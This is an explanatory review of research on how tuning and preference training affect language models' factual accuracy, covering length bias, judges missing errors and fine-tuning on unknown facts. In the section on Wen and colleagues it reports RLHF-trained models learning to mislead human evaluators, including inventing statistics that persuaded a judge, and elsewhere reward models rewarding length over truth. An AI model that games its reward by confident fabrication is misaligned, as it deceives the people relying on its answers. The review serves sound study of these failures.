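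The team calculated that the final layer alone accounted for an average of 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, as well as all of the reduction in toxic and unsafe answers. The LIMA row is one of the few direct measurements of how LIMA's data affects truthfulness. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose, but because the score combines the two properties, the gain could come from more true answers, more informative ones or both.

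One of the printed examples is a question about the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With its final layer adjusted, it wrote out each step and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but added them up incorrectly to $894. Llama-2-chat gave the right total, $694. Style can therefore improve correctness, since the step-by-step format brought the model much closer to a correct method, but the format also made the wrong total look well supported.

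Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to the final layer. Their own version of the hypothesis counts the information a model needs for a task. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

P is a program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits, including any prompt, training data or adjusted weights it contains. For example, T could be school maths problems such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", with one point for each correct answer, and δ could be 90%. Without a language model, the shortest program that reaches 90% would presumably be very long. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a short program is enough for many such tasks if it can use a pretrained model.

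The results fit this version of the hypothesis. With an empty prompt, the pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it only to 78.4%, and much larger programs brought no substantial further improvement.

This largely reconciles the hypothesis with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A little information can produce a large first gain, but each later gain requires much more. Both groups' results fit this pattern, and the groups disagree mainly about whether the hypothesis implied that a little information would also be enough for the last few points.

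Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after the models' developers tuned them. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the tuned version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. They take this to mean that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the tuning data, which may explain part of the difference. The measured lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. The main experiments cover maths, translation and instruction following, so they don't show how much information a model would need to write long answers with few false claims.

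### Full answers as a learned format

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that tuned models learn thoroughness as part of a format. The researchers gave models 40 prompts, such as a request to explain how vaccines work, and added a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o compared each answer with one written without the restriction and scored both on how thoroughly they covered the topic.

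All seven tuned models gave less comprehensive answers, with average losses between 17% and 48%. The team repeated the test on the base model for three of them.

| Model | Base, all eight restrictions | Tuned, all eight restrictions | Base, no commas | Tuned, no commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% | −2% | −71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% | −18% | −31% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% | −8% | −24% |

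The base models showed no consistent collapse, and their answers improved under some restrictions. The contrast with the tuned models is very large for Qwen but modest for Mistral. Banning "the" lowered the score of Mistral's base model by 24%, slightly more than the 20% drop for its tuned version. The base models also started from lower scores, so their scores had less room to fall.

Tuned models can still write full answers under the restrictions. Three of them answered freely and then rewrote the result without commas or without "the". The rewritten answers kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the models followed the ban from the start. The comparison slightly favours rewriting, because only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the short answers were not due to a lack of knowledge.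 Qwen's answers also fell from 448 words to 113 when the prompt ruled out only an opening such as "Certainly!", though that instruction could reasonably imply that the answer should be brief.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes thoroughness depend on a few familiar templates, and that a model gives a minimal answer when it can't use them. The opening words seem to matter most. Tuned models under a restriction departed from their usual answer within the first one to three tokens, and both Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer. The amount of information in an answer can therefore depend on how it begins, even when the question and the model's knowledge stay the same.

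To check whether the shorter answers had lost content or only padding, the team had GPT-4o list the claims in each unrestricted answer and look for them in the restricted one. It found about half of them. That figure probably overstates the loss, since two unrestricted answers to the same question would also make somewhat different claims. Without bullet points, Mistral's answers were 5% longer than the originals but kept only 59% of their claims.

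The claim count doesn't show whether the missing claims were true, but ten evaluators with scientific or technical training rated the restricted answers as less correct than the full ones, by 6% for Mistral, 11% for Llama and 22% for Qwen. If the tuned models had been padding their full answers with guesses, the restricted answers might have looked more accurate. The drops in correctness were less than half as large as those in comprehensiveness. The evaluators may have marked down less detailed answers in general, and the prompts covered well-known subjects, such as photosynthesis and supply and demand, on which models can produce many true claims.

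### Knowledge or guesses

These experiments suggest that tuning on a modest number of examples changes the length of a model's answers more than the facts it has stored. Tuning can still add facts, and it can also make stored ones harder to retrieve. But when a tuned model writes twice as much as its base model, most of the additional claims must come either from what it learned in pretraining or from guesses.

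The effect on precision then depends on how much the model knows about the subject. Suppose a model reliably knows 12 facts about a minor politician, states those first, and is right a quarter of the time when it guesses. An answer with 10 claims would be entirely correct. If tuning has taught the model to write 20 claims, it has to guess at 8 of them and gets about 2 right, so 14 of the 20 are true and precision falls to 70%. The longer answer contains more true claims and scores slightly higher on F1@20 (0.70 compared with 0.67), but six of its claims are false. If the same model knew 50 facts about a famous politician, it could write all 20 claims without guessing.

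## What human raters and AI judges reward

Suppose a model has written both answers about the minor politician, the short one with no false claims and the long one with six. The kind it learns to write depends partly on who grades them. Developers use ratings from people and AI judges to select tuning examples and to train reward models, which predict such ratings and guide preference optimisation. If the graders like the extra detail and miss the errors, training will favour the longer answer.

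### Ratings of models that imitate ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They then had 71 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

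The factual tests gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The conversations did teach the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after training. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is completely wrong.

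The drop from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer. A chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right name, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with such tests. The remaining gap to ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the ratings. But the team did not count the errors in the answers that the crowd workers compared, so the claim that the workers missed errors is an inference. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

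### Errors that people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested directly whether quality ratings reflect the errors in a text. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

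In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true rates. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
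| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most there. Tone may not be the only cause, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss on that ground. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so a reward model trained on them could learn to favour a confident tone.

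The workers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across all the experiments was just over £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, though, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Preference optimisation can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, then trained both further by reinforcement learning. For the passage questions, they used two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. For programming, they based the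 reward on a few simple tests, to imitate how people check code.

The team gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The models' correctness barely improved, but people approved their answers more often. The figures below are percentages, except the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

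| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, one argument for a wrong answer included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access research, and the person judging it cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

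Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore comes from what the reward measures, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is a hard test of human judgement. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read closely in three minutes. Even before the extra training, people were wrong on more than 40% of the passage questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The task also differs from writing a detailed factual answer because the model had to defend one of two options.

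### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF depends on answer length, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack uses votes on Stack Exchange answers, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences about conversations.

They sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from a large increase in length. They then divided the average gain within bins by the total gain.

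| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the model before RLHF, with AI judges that may themselves favour length. For the fourth row, the team replaced the reward model with the formula

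R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the answer's length and L is a target length. The formula contains no information about quality, yet it worked about as well as the trained reward models.

In the last row, picking the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD gave longer texts than training for length did, but lower win rates, so training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying too far from the original model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the model to write more descriptively, though nobody checked whether the added description was true.

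Reward models also seem to exaggerate people's preference for longer answers. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

### Correcting a judge's taste for length

The AlpacaEval benchmark has the same problem. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

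Their correction estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m preferred to b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δlen/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x ].

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term is the general difference between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, Δlen is the difference in length between their two answers, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

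For example, suppose the first term is −0.4, the length term is +0.9 and the instruction term is zero. The model's predicted chance of winning is then logistic(0.5), or 62%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was favored only because it wrote more.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Before the correction, an open model tuned on preferences had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long. Afterwards, both had win rates of about 30%.

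The correction doesn't add a check on truth, because the regression starts from the judge's original verdicts. Suppose two models write answers of equal length with 20 claims each, but one gets 18 right and the other 10. If the judge misses the errors, it will rate the models equally, and the correction will change nothing. Agreement with Chatbot Arena isn't a check on truth either, since Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its users may attend to surface features rather than factuality.

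Adding an error count to the regression would not solve the problem. Someone would first have to count the errors, and setting that term to zero would predict the judge's choice between answers with equally many errors, removing any influence errors had on the choice. Rewarding accuracy requires measuring it separately, as preference methods that use factuality labels do. However, Amatya and colleagues found that one such reward also rises with claims that are true but off-topic.

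### Whether current judges notice factual errors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results, and AI judges seem to do best when they check one claim at a time. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), an AI judge checked 500 atomic claims and correctly judged 92% of those from short answers and 94% of those from long ones, so length did not make this task harder. But a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss errors. If 90% of the claims are true, a judge that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time.

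*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to answers and checked whether their scores fell. Language-model judges generally tracked the errors less well than the other methods tested. One practical alternative was to split the answer into sentences and check them with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text supports another.

Errors that researchers insert may also be easier to notice than those models make naturally. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes 213 sets of answers with natural errors and 269 with errors a model was told to make. While the test was being built, reward models had the most difficulty when all the wrong answers were natural ones. For the final test, GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set, and the researchers discarded the roughly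 30% of sets on which the two disagreed. A reward model's score on the remaining sets may therefore overstate how well it handles errors that even strong judges dispute.

An AI judge may also lack the knowledge to assess an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to errors in GPT-written text because neither model can recognise them. It also found judges unreliable at detecting made-up facts in summaries of clinical documents. Arithmetic is easier to judge because the judge can redo the calculation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5 gave specific reasons for its scores, noting for instance that an answer said 348 terabytes when the correct figure was about 148. One of the researchers agreed with the AI judge on 74 of 80 quality comparisons.

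Judges can notice that something is wrong with an answer and still grade it too leniently. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well assistants remember information about their users, breaks down 96 mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 made as a judge. The model marked 21 wrong answers as correct, another 30 as merely incomplete, and 11 as over-informative. The breakdown covers only mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the judge was wrong overall.

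A longer answer can also look professional while containing serious errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a Polish legal qualification exam. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the longest answer, at more than 3,500 words, and human judges found that it contradicted itself and cited legal provisions that don't exist. An AI judge's grades differed substantially from the human judges' grades.

Judges may not follow their instructions closely, so telling them to check accuracy, which LIMA's grading scale did not do, may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical conversations while keeping the answers the same, so the judge should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a LLaMA model. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked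 their quality by hand. A few faulty reversals may remain, but they are unlikely to explain such low rates.

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be combined into a single rate of missed errors. The judges include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are older than the strongest models of autumn 2026, so current systems may do better.

### When longer answers deserve higher ratings

A preference for detail is often reasonable. Someone who asks how to bake bread needs the quantities and the oven temperature, and an answer without them is worse even if every sentence is true. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of Korean legal question answering, found that an AI judge often accepted generic answers that left out necessary specifics, such as the name of the responsible ministry. People marked those answers down as imprecise.

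The same judge also penalised answers for being more specific than the reference answer, so AI judges don't always reward detail. It still agreed with people in 88.3% of cases. A short reference answer can apparently reverse the usual bias towards detail, but it risks penalising useful information.

Length also correlates with quality in many tasks, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove a flaw. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. On technical questions, where an answer's quality may be easier to judge, shorter answers can even earn higher rewards. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preferences so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. The AI judges preferred these shorter answers 57% of the time.

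Raters with more time can do better than those in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The correct answers to the passage questions come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But extra time does not guarantee a safe reward, since the task-specific reward model also learned from people with no time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading. A reward model may fail to learn what careful raters noticed. The evidence on search tools is weaker, because Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look facts up but did not compare them with workers who were not told to.

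### Separating a taste for detail from missed errors

A grader might prefer a long answer with six false claims to a short correct one for at least three reasons. The grader may have missed the errors, noticed them but valued the extra information more, or just liked longer answers. A single preference doesn't show which reason applied, so the imitation study's ratings are hard to interpret.

*BabelJudge* (2026), a set of tests for AI judges, alters the numbers in a text and leaves the rest alone, so that only the text's accuracy changes. A judge that gives both versions the same score has either missed the errors or ignored them, and asking the judge to list false statements can show which.

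Other tests change only the length. *BabelJudge* also adds repeated sentences, which make the answer longer and worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes longer and shorter rewrites that keep the same facts. Because the longer versions in these tests add no facts, they can show that a judge prefers wordiness but not how much it values additional facts.

Combining the two approaches would tell researchers more. They could start with a short correct answer and write two longer versions, one that adds ten true claims and one that adds ten plausible false ones. A grader who prefers only the true longer version to the short answer values detail and detects errors. A grader who prefers both longer versions to the short answer equally often, and marks no errors in the false one, can't tell true detail from false.

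Wen and colleagues paid people for correct verdicts, which also removes most of the effect of taste, because a rater who likes an argument but knows it is wrong earns more by rejecting it. Their results are therefore the clearest evidence that people failed to detect errors.

Hosking and colleagues' data suggest that raters sometimes neglect accuracy because they don't look for errors. Some workers marked errors before rating overall quality, while others rated only quality. For almost every kind of error, the first group's ratings tracked the marked errors more closely. Asking raters to look for mistakes before they choose could therefore make preference data more sensitive to accuracy, but only to the mistakes they find.

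## Fine-tuning experiments with facts the model does and does not know

Tuning could lower accuracy even if nobody rewarded errors and every training answer were true, because some answers contain facts that the base model never learned. Suppose a training response gives the birth date of an obscure politician. If the base model has already learned the date, the example teaches it to use that knowledge. Otherwise, it can fit the example only by memorising the date or by learning to produce a plausible date whenever someone asks for a biography. If it learns to produce plausible dates, it would do so for other people too. Memorising the date might also damage facts the model had already stored, because it changes the model's parameters.

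Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on short questions with one right answer, since they can then check beforehand what the model knows.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they collected one answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and 16 random samples. They sorted each question into one of four categories based on its 170 answers.

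| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% | The capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | Scott McGrew's job (journalist) |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where Benedict is (Hubbard County) |

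The Unknown label seems reliable, since the tuned models later answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

The team built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions and tested the tuned models on new questions. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were Unknown, test accuracy peaked after the model had learned most of the known half and only a few of the Unknown ones, and then it declined. When the team stopped training at the peak, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole training set, the Unknown examples clearly lowered accuracy.

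To measure the effect, the team counted how many known examples (N_K) and Unknown examples (N_U) the model had learned after each pass, out of N in total. A linear regression gave

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_K/N) − 8.3 · (N_U/N).

When half the training examples are Known and half are Unknown, a model that has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Learning the Unknown ones too should lower its score to about 36.4%. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on kinds of fact that were absent from training, so learning where an obscure town is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for.

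They also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, stopped early | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

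After 50 passes on Unknown facts, the model could answer only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always got right. MaybeKnown examples worked best for training because they taught the model to retrieve facts that the base model answered correctly only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model uses the facts it has already learned.

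In another test, the answer to every Unknown training question was replaced with "I don't know". Accuracy on the test questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer lowered it. But the model declined to answer about 41% of the questions, so the share of all test questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

These results don't show that LIMA's training did similar damage. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes, the same range in which Gekhman and colleagues' models performed best, although the models and data were very different. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one base model and caution that filtering out unknown facts still needs testing on long answers. Meta still drew on the idea when it tuned Llama 3, aligning the examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

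### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a tuned model answers when it lacks the knowledge. They reason that a model that can't work out the right answer to each unfamiliar training question can still reduce its error by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

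P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the training signal for example i, and L is the training loss. P is a single distribution of answers that the model would use for all of these questions, whatever they ask. The hypothesis is that a tuned model moves towards P_unf as questions become less familiar.

The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as their answer. Both models did well on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the model trained on the first set gave answers spread over all four letters, while the other answered B or C more often.

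The model can also learn to admit ignorance by default. When the team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the tuned model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of questions this label regardless of familiarity, the model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed, since it had nothing to gain by abstaining. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained. With these rewards, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above 60%.

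In longer texts, a model's default response to unfamiliar subjects includes a typical level of detail. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies and on plots of films and books. In their examples, as the subjects became less familiar, the model kept giving about the same amount of detail, but more of it was wrong. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show from the 1950s, it wrongly described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy.

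They then trained this model further, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Checking every answer during training would have been too slow, so they used a reward model to predict the scores. A reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 overrated text about unfamiliar subjects, because its training data included high scores for claims it could not verify. Training the reward model on Llama-2-7B's own answers, which mostly scored low on such subjects, avoided this problem.

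| Training | True claims in biographies (%) | True claims in plots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on reference texts only | 47 | 45 |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53 | 54 |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64 | 80 |

The model in the last row made at least as many true claims as the model in the first row, and far fewer false ones. It described *Sam and Friends* only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

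### Known facts that tuning makes a model forget

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied how fine-tuning damages knowledge a model already has. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes invented details about subjects the model never knew. Their results therefore don't directly measure the false claims that a model adds to make an answer fuller.

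The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions. During the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended near 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

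Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown facts, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. But training only on HighlyKnown facts lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from roughly 16% to 5% or less, while the standard mix kept it at about 14%. Removing every unfamiliar fact may therefore make it harder for the model to recall facts it barely knows.

### Self-distillation and attention-only training

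Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the forgetting. In self-distillation, they train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then train the model, now the "student", on the full mix with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill.

L_task is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. L_distill is the average over token positions of

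τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ) ).

Here z is a model's raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and is zero if they are identical. The temperature τ controls how strongly the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The team used τ = 0.5 and λ = 1. When a training example places an unfamiliar town in Greece, the task loss raises the probability of "Greece", while the distillation loss discourages unnecessary changes to the model's predictions.

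With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Methods that limited changes to the model's parameters worked less well, leaving accuracy between 78% and 84%. In another experiment, comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position protected old facts as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens gave no protection.

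If developers don't need the model to learn new facts, they can update only its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. They freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all parameters | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
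| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Standard, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8 |

Attention layers may not be special in this respect. When the team updated one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and scored 91.8% on old ones. When they updated another part, it learned 24.2% and scored 88.3%. Forgetting seems to depend on how much the model learns, regardless of which parameters change. For the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, so they had to update only one of its sets of weights. Developers would need to test the method on each model.

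### A test on ordinary instruction data

The team also tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, in which facts are scattered through ordinary instructions and responses. A larger model picked out the facts and wrote questions about them. The team measured accuracy on 229 held-out questions that the Qwen model had reliably answered before tuning. To assess general quality, they used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the Qwen model's answers with reference answers on 200 AlpacaEval instructions.

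| Training | AlpacaEval after four passes (%) | Accuracy after five passes (%) | Change from peak (points) | Change from start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 | | |
| Standard | 50.5 | 79.5 | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 | −0.9 | +4.3 |

The 7.4-point fall is measured from the peak of 86.9%. That peak is the same for all three methods, and standard tuning reached it after the third pass. Compared with the model before tuning, standard tuning lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 questions. The AlpacaEval scores of standard tuning and self-distillation are too close to tell apart, because the untuned model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% when the team repeated the test. The evidence supports the more modest claim that self-distillation preserved more known facts without a visible loss in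 rated quality.

The timing of the accuracy loss is more worrying than its size, because a developer who chooses a checkpoint by preference ratings alone could easily pass over the most accurate one. Kaplan and colleagues reported AlpacaEval scores after the fourth pass because standard tuning and self-distillation got their best ratings then. By that point, accuracy under standard tuning had already dropped from 86.9% to 80.3%.

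### Guessing, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues then tested three possible explanations for the forgetting.

| Explanation | How new facts do harm | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | Every example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows | Similar harm from any unknown facts |
| Limited capacity | New facts take up space and displace old ones | Widespread harm that grows with the number of facts |
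| Interference | Similar subjects have overlapping internal representations, so learning about one disturbs the others | Harm mainly to facts about similar subjects |

To separate them, the team invented up to a million places and assigned each to a country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, while training on a million with random identifiers lowered it by about 4.

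The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two fragments of each name-like name with random ones. The next table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity, measured before tuning, is the cosine between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
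|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence for interference. If the model were running out of space, a million random identifiers should have done much more damage. Learned guessing can't explain the contrast either, because both kinds of place were paired with the same number of definite answers.

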